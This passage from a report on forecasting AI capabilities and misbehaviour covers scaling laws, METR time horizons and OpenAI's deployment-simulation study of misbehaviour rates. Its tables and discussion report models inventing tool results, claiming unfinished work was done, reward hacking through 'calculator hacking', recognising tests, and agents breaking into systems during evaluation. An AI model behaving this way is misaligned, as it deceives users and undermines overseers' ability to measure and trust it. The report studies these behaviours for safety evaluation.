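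Models trained on human choices may still fail in new situations. On 18 experiments unlike those in training, only three of the 14 models Oh and Gobet trained beat the best model not trained on human choices. Larger models transferred better, and Centaur, which is much larger than any of these, improves on Llama in unfamiliar tasks. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how predictable people are in familiar experiments. If Centaur predicts a set of choices much better than a theory does, the theory is missing something.

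Centaur can help researchers find better theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents invent theories of how people choose between two products, design experiments to tell the theories apart and run those experiments on Centaur. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories' predictions of how often people chose a product were typically off by about 14 and 18 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two textbook theories the search started from.

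For this to work, the simulator only had to resemble people where the competing theories disagreed. But this was a single run, on a task close to Centaur's training data.

### Learning from the brain

The *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap, in which Mineault and colleagues weigh up what the brain could offer AI designers, contains eight proposals. Some, such as training AI on brain recordings, aim to make systems more robust or give them better goals. Four bear more directly on prediction:

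- Simulating a brain in detail would require a map of its wiring and measurements of its cells.
- "Embodied digital twins" would learn from recordings of brain activity and behaviour, then control simulated bodies in virtual environments.
- Better cognitive architectures would combine existing models of human reasoning under uncertainty with large neural networks.
- Neuroscientists' methods could help researchers look inside AI models, although Jonas and Kording's microprocessor shows how such methods can mislead.

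Mineault and colleagues argue that people already have experience dealing with human-like intelligence, so an AI that worked like a person would be more familiar. That familiarity helps somewhat with prediction, though people often surprise one another.

Since the roadmap appeared in 2024, progress has been greatest on small pieces of animal brains. In 2025, neuroscientists published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, together with recordings from tens of thousands of its neurons. A related model predicts how such neurons respond to videos the mouse has not seen. A human brain is about a million times larger than that piece of cortex, so nobody will be simulating the shop's employee from his neurons soon. Centaur, which learned from choices alone, is a much more practical kind of simulation.

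### Experiments on the AI model itself

Psychologists often find out why people make mistakes by creating situations in which different causes would produce different mistakes. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player must discover a hidden rule, such as sorting by colour, which later changes without warning. Some players keep following the old rule, while others find the right rule and then stop following it. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur made both errors substantially more often than people do. A shop could use the same design to test whether its AI agent keeps applying last month's refund policy or forgets the new one halfway through a conversation.

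The shop could also investigate why its agent sometimes tells customers that it has sent money when it hasn't. Suppose the shop writes four versions of the same conversation and runs each 500 times. The payment record is either clear or confusing, and the customer asks either once or repeatedly. If the false statements nearly disappear whenever the record is clear, the agent has probably been misreading the confusing record. If they become more common when the customer persists, even with a clear record, better records won't solve the problem.

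The shop should write down what each explanation predicts before running the test, then check the best one on conversations that were not used to choose it. It should also invent its own tasks, because famous experiments may be in a model's training data and the model may repeat the published results. Changing a task's story, as Binz and colleagues did from spaceships to magic carpets, is one way to disguise a familiar task.

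Theories of human error are a useful source of ideas for these experiments, but they may not fit the agent. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used Psych-201, a collection of experiments with 208,021 participants, to compare how well models predict people before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The training made the models worse in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But among Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following grew from 0.02 in one generation to 0.16 three generations later. A designer who expects an assistant to share a human bias should therefore test for it.

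These experiments can show that one explanation of an agent's behaviour fits better than another under the conditions the shop chose. They cannot yet verify that the agent meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must or must not do. An agent that recognises the test may behave differently with real customers, and an update can change the result.

### When simulated customers can stand in for real ones

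Developers often test an agent by having a second AI assistant play the customer. The findings on assistant training suggest that this is a poor default, because a model without that training, or one trained on human behaviour as Centaur was, may imitate people better. Giving the assistant a persona, such as a 35-year-old German woman, probably won't fix the problem. When Binz and colleagues gave models participants' ages, genders, nationalities and other details, the models predicted what each individual did almost no better. Such descriptions may still make a group of simulated customers more varied.

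Jagadish and colleagues suggest using simulated people when the theories being tested make clearly different predictions and the task is close to the simulator's training data, and using real people otherwise. Simulated customers could therefore help the shop choose between two versions of the agent when one pays five times as many wrongful refunds as the other. They are much less reliable for choosing between versions whose wrongful refunds differ by a tenth, or for predicting how people will react to a kind of service they have never used.

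Before relying on the simulation, the shop should compare it with some real conversations that were not used to build it. The simulated customers must hold whole conversations unaided. The comparison should focus on behaviour that affects refunds, such as how often customers ask again after a refusal, give a false purchase date or give up, which matters much more than whether their spelling mistakes are realistic.

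Suppose 30 per cent of 200 real customers ask again after the agent refuses them, but only 10 per cent of 200 simulated ones do. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight percentage points, so the simulated customers give up too easily. If the agent wrongly pays 1 per cent of those who accept its refusal and 5 per cent of those who ask again, the simulation predicts 140 wrongful refunds for every 10,000 refused customers, but the true figure is 220. The shop can correct the forecast by giving more weight to the simulated customers who ask again, provided that they argue much as real ones do.

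It should also check that the simulation responds correctly to change. If the shop has records from before and after it began explaining its refusals, it can make the same change in the simulation and see whether complaints fall by a similar amount. It can also shuffle or delete parts of the conversation, as Oh and Gobet did, to see whether the simulated customers are responding to what the agent tells them.

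A simulation that passes these checks is useful for predicting ordinary customers in familiar conditions. It is little help in predicting a fraudster who spends a week looking for the one message that works, because the data includes hardly anyone like him. To find that message, the shop needs people or programs that try to break the agent.

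## Predicting what a model will be able to do before it is trained

The shop can run simulated customers only against an agent that already exists. The company that trains the underlying model has to make some of its predictions much earlier, because a large training run can take months and cost a lot of money. The company's main tool is the scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its size and the amount of text it learns from.

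### Fitting a curve to small models

The developer trains many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measures how well each one predicts text it has not seen. The usual measure is the loss, the same average of −ln *p* that Binz and colleagues used to score Centaur, except that *p* is now the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The developer then fits a curve to these losses and extends it to the size of the model it wants to build.

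In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this with more than 400 models and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

Here *L* is the predicted loss, *N* is the number of weights (or parameters) in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were, since even a perfect reader can't know how "My favourite colour is" will end. *A* sets how much loss the model's limited size adds, and *a* sets how quickly that added loss shrinks as the model grows. *B* and *b* do the same for the limited amount of training data.

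Their estimates were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 \approx 1.94.$$

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 14 per cent. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so its training took a similar amount of computing power. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. DeepMind concluded that developers had been building models too large for their data, and Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on most tests.

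The published constants were slightly wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and fitted the curve again. They got *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37. For Chinchilla, their unrounded constants give a loss of 1.97, about 0.04 higher than the original formula gives. The gap grows further along the curve. For a model with a hundred times as many weights and a hundred times as much data, the original formula predicts 1.75 and the corrected one 1.85.

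### From average loss to a particular skill

People use a model for what it can do, and it can gain an ability with almost no change in its loss. Suppose the answers to multiplication problems make up one token in every 100,000 of the test text. If the probability that a model gives to the right answers rises from 1 to 90 per cent, the model has learned to multiply, but its average loss falls by only ln(90)/100,000, or 0.000045, which is too small to see on the loss curve.

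Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this combination of smooth loss and erratic skills in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples was three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

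OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. These forecasts were mostly good, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

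Another trend reversed on a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to say whether someone was right to take a bet, judging by the odds and ignoring the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but it got almost everything right.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the tests.

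Their argument is easiest to see with a task of ten steps, all of which must be right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^{10}$:

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A developer who gives each model a hundred multi-step tasks and counts only the tasks completed correctly will probably see no successes from models that get 50 or 60 per cent of the steps right. As accuracy improves further, she will see what looks like a sudden leap. If she scored each step separately, she would see steady improvement and could forecast the leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one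 of which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. If a refund takes ten correct steps, a customer gets no refund when the model completes only nine. The developer also has to know in advance which steps to score, which is easy for addition but hard for running a shop. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found that some jumps remain under smoother scoring. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level.

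In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues described a further complication with multiple-choice tests. As a model grows, the probability it gives to the right answer may rise from 20 to 30 per cent while the probability it gives to one wrong answer rises from 25 to 40 per cent. The model would still get the question wrong. To forecast its score, the developer also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

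### Newer methods and their errors

Many forecasters first predict a model's loss from computing power, then predict its test score from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, collected existing data on the second step and found that scores closely followed a straight-line trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

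Other papers report better results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark scores directly from the training budget, without using the loss, and finds that scores on several popular benchmarks follow a regular curve. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also takes into account the amount of text the model receives with each question. Its formula, fitted to modified versions of Llama 2, also worked well on held-out models whose training budgets covered a thousandfold range.

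*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict another model's accuracy. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on unfamiliar families of models. But it needs a record of how the model's accuracy has changed so far, so it is better suited to forecasting the rest of a training run than to deciding whether to start one.

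These findings conflict less than they seem to. Accuracy often follows simple curves under controlled conditions, according to the review of earlier work in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). A developer can therefore forecast fairly well if it keeps the same kind of data, network and training method, but developers of leading models rarely keep all three the same. Bengio and colleagues also report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power as it answers. A curve fitted to the initial training leaves those gains out.

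Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article in Swedish, reports that OpenAI's figures for perplexity, another way of expressing loss, recently broke their earlier trend while two broad indexes of capability did not. To explain the gap, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, hypothesizes that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs.

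### Forecasts from past trends

People outside the leading companies usually can't fit scaling laws to those companies' models, because they don't know the sizes or the data. They extend trends in published scores instead. At the end of 2024, 421 people took part in a survey about where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the best scores a year later:

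| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts missed by about ten percentage points on average, which is good considering how far the scores moved. The participants were mostly junior people who expected rapid progress, so other groups might have done worse.

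The forecasters' biggest miss in the table was on cybersecurity. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. That outcome alone is weak evidence of a bad forecast, but Epoch AI read the forecasters' reasons and found that many had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help. They therefore got two of the questions that mattered most for safety wrong.

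METR's "time horizon" puts progress on a scale that doesn't stop at 100 per cent. METR records how long skilled people take over each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to a model. It fits a curve like the one for capability near the start of this report, with the human time *t* as the difficulty:

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big).$$

*P* is the model's chance of success, β is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

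In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour, and METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend by twenty months gives about seven hours for November 2026. The most recent models had been improving faster, with a doubling time nearer four months, which gives 32 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours that November. The trend continued, but a forecaster had to know whether to extend all of it or only the recent, faster part.

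In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and about 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded from this estimate that her forecast was much too low. November's figure was 27 hours, so her forecast now looks rather good, and she seems to have abandoned it too quickly.

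Replacing the tasks also changes the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR updated its task set in January 2026, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which changes the growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold. A post from that time, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. By November 2026 it had not slowed. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

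The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. But a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

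The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had been rising by 15.5 points a year when Cotra made her forecasts. Its top score was then 154, and she predicted 169 for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The 20-point rise took about twelve months, whereas at the old rate it would have taken between fifteen and sixteen months.

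### What the scores leave out

Even a correct forecast of a model's benchmark score may poorly predict how well it does useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's tasks, and that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of them useful.

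Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are hard to interpret because the tasks differ, but some gap is to be expected. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it.

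METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99 per cent success. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A shop that wants its agent to handle 99 out of 100 refunds correctly therefore can't tell from METR's chart whether it will.

### A forecast that changed in three months

Forecasts of broader milestones have been less stable than forecasts of scores. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75 per cent.

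The group forecasts when an AI company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it an even chance of happening before 2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that month in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed and they felt somewhat more confident. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

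The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

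Lifland and colleagues were right to treat this as important evidence, but others cannot easily check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3. If the figure were near the bottom of that range, there would be little for the model to explain. Lifland and colleagues also extended several simpler trends, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. A developer planning its safety work should prepare for the earlier dates without relying on any of them.

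### What a designer can do with the forecast

A capability forecast is most useful for deciding which tests and precautions to prepare. Good tests take months to build, and METR had to write harder tasks because the old ones could no longer distinguish between the best models. If the shop's supplier expects its next model to work unaided for a day, the shop needs test conversations that last for hundreds of messages. If the model will probably be much better at hacking, its developer should secure its test computers before training starts, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

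It makes sense to prepare for the high end of the forecast, because having people use a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has measured, as happens when a test is ready a year late, is worse than wasting some money on a test that is ready a year early. Cotra's 80th percentile of about 40 hours would have been a better basis for planning than her median.

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it won't be able to do anything seriously harmful. A forecast can support this argument if it predicts that the model will fall far short of the necessary skill, but the support is weak if it predicts only that the model will fail most of the time. In the ten-step example, raising the model's success rate on each step from 70 to 90 per cent raises its success rate on the whole task from under 3 per cent to more than a third.

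Capability forecasts don't cover how a model will choose to act. A developer may be able to use a scaling law to predict that its next model will be capable of writing a convincing lie about a refund, but not whether the model will tell one. That depends partly on examples and rewards that the developer may not choose until late in training, so developers generally can't forecast how often a model will misbehave until they have a model to test.

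## Predicting how often a model will misbehave in use

Developers can test a trained model's behavior before releasing it. These pre-deployment evaluations are useful for showing that a model can misbehave, but their scores are poor estimates of how often it will misbehave in use.

### Why test scores don't give rates

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's model Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests in tests. Predicting how often Beam will give harmful answers in use also requires knowing what share of real requests are harmful and whether they resemble the test requests. If they do, and one real request in a thousand is harmful, Beam will give a harmful answer to about 11 requests in every 100,000. If one in ten thousand is harmful, it will do so for about 1 in every 100,000.

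Developers deliberately test models on unrepresentative prompts, because a few hundred ordinary requests would probably produce no failures. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test, for example, consists of real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares scores on this test with rates in real use. On the prompts about hate, GPT-5.1 broke the rules 15.9 per cent of the time. In ordinary use it did so in 38 of every 100,000 replies, about 400 times less often. The next model, GPT-5.2, broke the rules on only 2.1 per cent of the test prompts, nearly an eightfold improvement, but its rate in ordinary use only halved.

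Tests also miss some failures that occur in use. The Challenging Prompts on extremism gave a rate of 0.0 per cent for all four models that Williams and colleagues studied, although the rate in use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. A test can also miss a whole kind of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff a model trained for very long tasks, saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed, and paused access while it built new evaluations.

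Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation tries to avoid all three problems by giving the new model real conversations that users had with an older one. The method has five steps:

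1. The developer picks messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The developer adds any important new kinds to its list, fixes a way of measuring each one, and records how often each occurs in the simulated replies. These rates are its forecasts.
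5. If it releases the model, it applies the same measurements to real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

When its supplier offers an upgrade, the kitchenware shop could take last month's conversations, stop each one at a customer's message, let the upgraded agent answer, and count the wrongful refunds. Before the agent's first release, the shop has no such conversations. It would have to use customers' exchanges with staff instead, and customers may send staff different messages than they would send an agent.

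The simulation covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a customer would respond to the new agent or what the agent would do next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

The researchers studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Around 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4. An automated process first removed information that could identify users. The researchers left out people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, as well as business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Their rates therefore describe only part of what people do with the models.

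The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine concerned misaligned actions, such as inventing the results of a search. For each category, another model, GPT-5 Thinking, followed fixed instructions to grade only the last reply in each conversation.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts and tests, which means that they filed them publicly in advance. They registered three hypotheses:

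- The simulation would forecast rates better than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.
- It would also forecast them better than an estimate from Challenging Prompts scores.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

The team filed the first version of its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made both sets without seeing the results, but only the first set before the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

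### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common from one release to the next. Across all 20 categories, it correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts cover nine of the categories, which had 13 changes that large. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them correctly (92 per cent), and Challenging Prompts seven (54 per cent).

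These percentages make the advantage look bigger than it would be in practice. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts came from extremism, where its scores were all zero and so gave no direction of change. A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change a lot. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three releases. The predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in line. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

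The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster who knows only which ones are common will already score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Repeating the old rates was in fact the harder method to beat. The simulation forecast 11 of the 20 categories better, but it was no better overall, so the first hypothesis failed. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would give the simulation a result at least this favourable about 66 per cent of the time (p = 0.66). These are some of the rates, per 100,000 replies:

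| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
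| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where false statements about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. In the second row, the simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose, so the prediction would have misled a developer.

The overall result also depends on how the researchers scored the forecasts. If *p* is the predicted rate and θ the observed one, the score for each category is

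$$-\big(\theta \ln p + (1-\theta)\ln(1-p)\big),$$

and lower is better. This measures how surprising the observed conversations would be to someone who believed the forecast. Errors in common behaviours count for more. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low and cost more than the one for calculator hacking, which was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues write that in practice they care more about such ratios, but they chose this score because it suits statistical testing.

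The simulation did better where rates had changed more. It predicted more accurately than the old rates did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Successive models are often alike, so assuming no change is a good forecast on average, but it can never warn of an increase.

The simulation predicted better than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their analysis, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates, and before they corrected it the same test gave p = 0.006. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look less predictive than they were. Williams and colleagues publish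 the results from before and after the corrections, and say they no longer count the corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts as confirming their second hypothesis.

The third hypothesis held, since the audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. A behaviour at the threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 replies should occur about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, and has only a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. But this argument depends on the audit detecting any behaviour that occurs ten times or more, and the evidence that it does comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking.

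### The largest miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training in a way its developers did not intend. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and found the problem, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

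For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. The old rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast.

An error like this can come from two places. The simulated environment may differ from the real one, for example because the browser tool works differently. Or people may ask the new model different things from what they asked the old one. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that users had started with GPT-5.4 itself. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model *X* replies to conversations taken from model *Y*, and $r(X)$ for *X*'s real rate. Then

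$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the whole forecast error. On the right, the first factor is the effect of using older conversations, and the second is the effect of the simulated environment.

Using older conversations never threw the forecast off by more than a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the environment must have cut the rate at least eightfold. Replaying more conversations would have made the forecast more precise without correcting this error.

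Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the system that serves users, and they have since changed this. That is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. But the two kinds of error sometimes partly cancel each other, so removing one could make some forecasts worse.

A developer can check for this problem before release by replaying the current model's past conversations and comparing how often it misbehaves in the replay with its known rate in real use. If the shop's current agent pays 20 wrongful refunds per 10,000 conversations in real use but only 5 in the replay, the shop shouldn't trust a forecast for the upgraded agent until it knows why the rates differ.

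Changes in traffic still matter. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's adjustments to the models after release, such as new standing instructions. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from long periods and now think the most recent ones would probably have worked better. They also warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, an agent that gains the ability to change delivery addresses may fail in ways that no old conversation would reveal. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages.

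### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts on the world. If the upgraded refund agent replays an old conversation with the real payment tool, it may send money to a customer whose case the shop closed weeks ago. Without the tool, it can't behave as it would in use.

Williams and colleagues address this by having a second model imitate the tools. When the agent tries to look up an order, for example, the second model writes the answer the order system would probably have given. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original sessions, GPT-5.5 replayed them, and GPT-5.4 imitated the tools.

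The imitation was poor until the researchers gave the second model more to work with:

- It could read the original session, so that the same request got the same answer, including any chance failure of a service.
- It had a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, and could run commands on it.
- It could search a database of past requests and the answers that tools gave.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

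To measure realism, they asked another model to judge which of two endings to a session was real and which was simulated. Without any of the four aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all four, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

A simulation that fools a judge can still produce an inaccurate forecast, because a small difference that the judge overlooks could change how an agent behaves. Stronger evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often when it replayed its own sessions with simulated tools as it had in the real sessions. The same method predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned in most categories. The original session is a less useful guide when a new agent approaches the task differently, which more capable agents are more likely to do.

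### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tested whether an outside auditor could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its compilers had offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let their chats be published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

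The forecasts were worse but still informative. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An auditor could use results like these to notice that one model invents facts far more often than another, but not to check a claim that the rate has fallen by a fifth.

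Outside auditors usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When the graders worked without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since it consists of ChatGPT conversations. It may not work as well for other companies' models or for agents.

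### Recognising a test

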